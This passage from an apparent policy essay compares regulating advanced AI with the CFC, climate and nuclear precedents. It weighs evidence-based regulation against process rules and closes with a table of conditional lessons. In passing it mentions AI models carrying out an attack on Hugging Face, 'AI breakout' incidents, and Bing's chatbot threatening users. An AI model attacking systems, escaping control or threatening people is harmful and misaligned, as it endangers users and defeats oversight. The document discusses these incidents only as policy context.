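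DuPont expected to profit from the replacements for CFCs, but no leading AI developer is in that position. AI companies compete by selling more capable models, so a limit on capability would restrict their main product without giving them a better one to sell. A company might accept a limit that also bound its rivals, but for protection against competition or disaster rather than for a new source of profit.

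Governments also want AI for their armed forces. In 2026, after signing contracts with many of the largest AI companies, the Pentagon said the American military was fast becoming an "AI-first fighting force", according to the German broadcaster DW. In this respect advanced AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to ozone-depleting chemicals, which armed forces used mainly as supplies they could replace. A government that expects AI to decide future wars has a reason to resist limits even if the companies accept them.

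### How AI differs from the earlier risks

AI changes much faster than the atmosphere does. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that waiting two years to restrict CFCs would do little damage. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) illustrated the progress of AI agents with a program that could book reservations and order groceries. Thirteen months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A treaty that took as long as the climate convention would probably regulate systems that were no longer in use.

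Only a few companies can build the most capable AI models, which should make regulation easier. In this respect AI resembles CFCs more than fossil fuels. The advantage is smaller once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because regulators cannot recall the copies.

Rivalry between states is a greater obstacle to limiting advanced AI than it was to protecting the ozone layer. The EPA estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did so. A country that limits its AI developers may fear giving a rival an economic and military advantage. Climate policy has a milder version of this problem. Nuclear arms control is a better comparison, but negotiators could count missiles, whereas governments have no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

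Finally, people already benefit from AI. They also benefited from CFCs and fossil fuels, so this does not rule out regulation, but it makes a general ban unlikely. Many of AI's benefits and dangers come from the same abilities, so it is hard to remove the dangers without losing the benefits. Hugging Face, for example, needed an AI model to investigate an attack by AI models.

### Evidence before rules, or rules to get evidence?

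Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 partly because he thought regulation should rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Other critics add that nobody can calculate the probability of an event that has never happened.

Casper and colleagues reply that demanding firm evidence before regulating delays the rules that would produce that evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report that outside researchers could learn from. Companies also help fund research on their own products. A record without disasters can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986.

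Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a model, much as a food regulator can ban an ingredient. Process rules govern how a developer works, for instance by requiring it to register models, assess risks and report incidents, much as a food regulator can require nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these cost less and provide the missing information.

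Early rules may still be wrong, and the California report warns that early decisions can be hard to reverse. The internet's designers wrote its basic protocols for a small community of trusted users, and the resulting security weaknesses lasted for decades. Many AI laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which is convenient to measure but may soon be a poor guide to danger. The report recommends that legislators include ways to update or replace such thresholds.

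Casper and colleagues also chose their precedents selectively. They cite tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change, where industry demanded more proof and the warnings turned out to be right. They leave out a counterexample, the early forecast that supersonic aircraft would destroy much of the ozone layer.

Process rules can fail too. Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident so narrowly that, according to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout had clearly met the definition by late November 2026. The EU's definition may not cover the Hugging Face attack either. These rules were meant to ensure that governments learned of dangerous behaviour, but they may not have required companies to report the best-known examples. Still, a legislature can widen a definition more easily than it can recover information that companies never had to keep.

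The two sides agree on more than the debate suggests. Bommasani was first author on the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy that Casper and colleagues criticise. He also helped lead the later California report, which recommended whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list. The report counts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when the evidence would justify limits on the models themselves.

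### Conditional lessons

In the table, "strong" means that several different cases support a lesson and none in this history clearly contradicts it. "Weak" means that the lesson depends on one or two cases or that the evidence conflicts.

| Lesson for advanced AI | Strength | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| If a rule is cheap and officials already have the power to impose it, they can act before a disaster. | Strong | American agencies banned CFC sprays on a forecast, and the EU and California adopted AI reporting duties before any catastrophe. |
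| If an incident occurs when a workable proposal is ready, it is more likely to produce a lasting rule. | Strong | Drafts or drafting bodies were ready for the health regulations after SARS and the conventions after Chernobyl. |
| If capable AI has no cheap substitute, governments will accept duties to report sooner than limits on capability. | Strong | The 1992 climate convention and the first AI laws followed this pattern, and nuclear winter led only to studies. |
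| If an AI disaster is large enough, governments will do what is needed to prevent the next one. | Weak | COVID-19 is a major counterexample. |
| If an incident hurts rival powers equally, they will cooperate. | Weak | The 2008 financial crisis supports this, but COVID-19 hurt every major power and divided them. |
| If officials agree in advance to rely on an independent scientific body, its findings can determine when they act. | Weak | The clearest example is the National Academy of Sciences' 1976 report on CFCs. |
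| If campaigners lead with jobs and children, they will get stronger laws against catastrophic risks. | Weak | The message test measured preferences, and laws often address only the harm that prompted them. |
| If strict rules would be profitable for leading companies, those companies will help to pass them. | Weak | DuPont is the main example, and AI companies have no comparable replacement to sell. |
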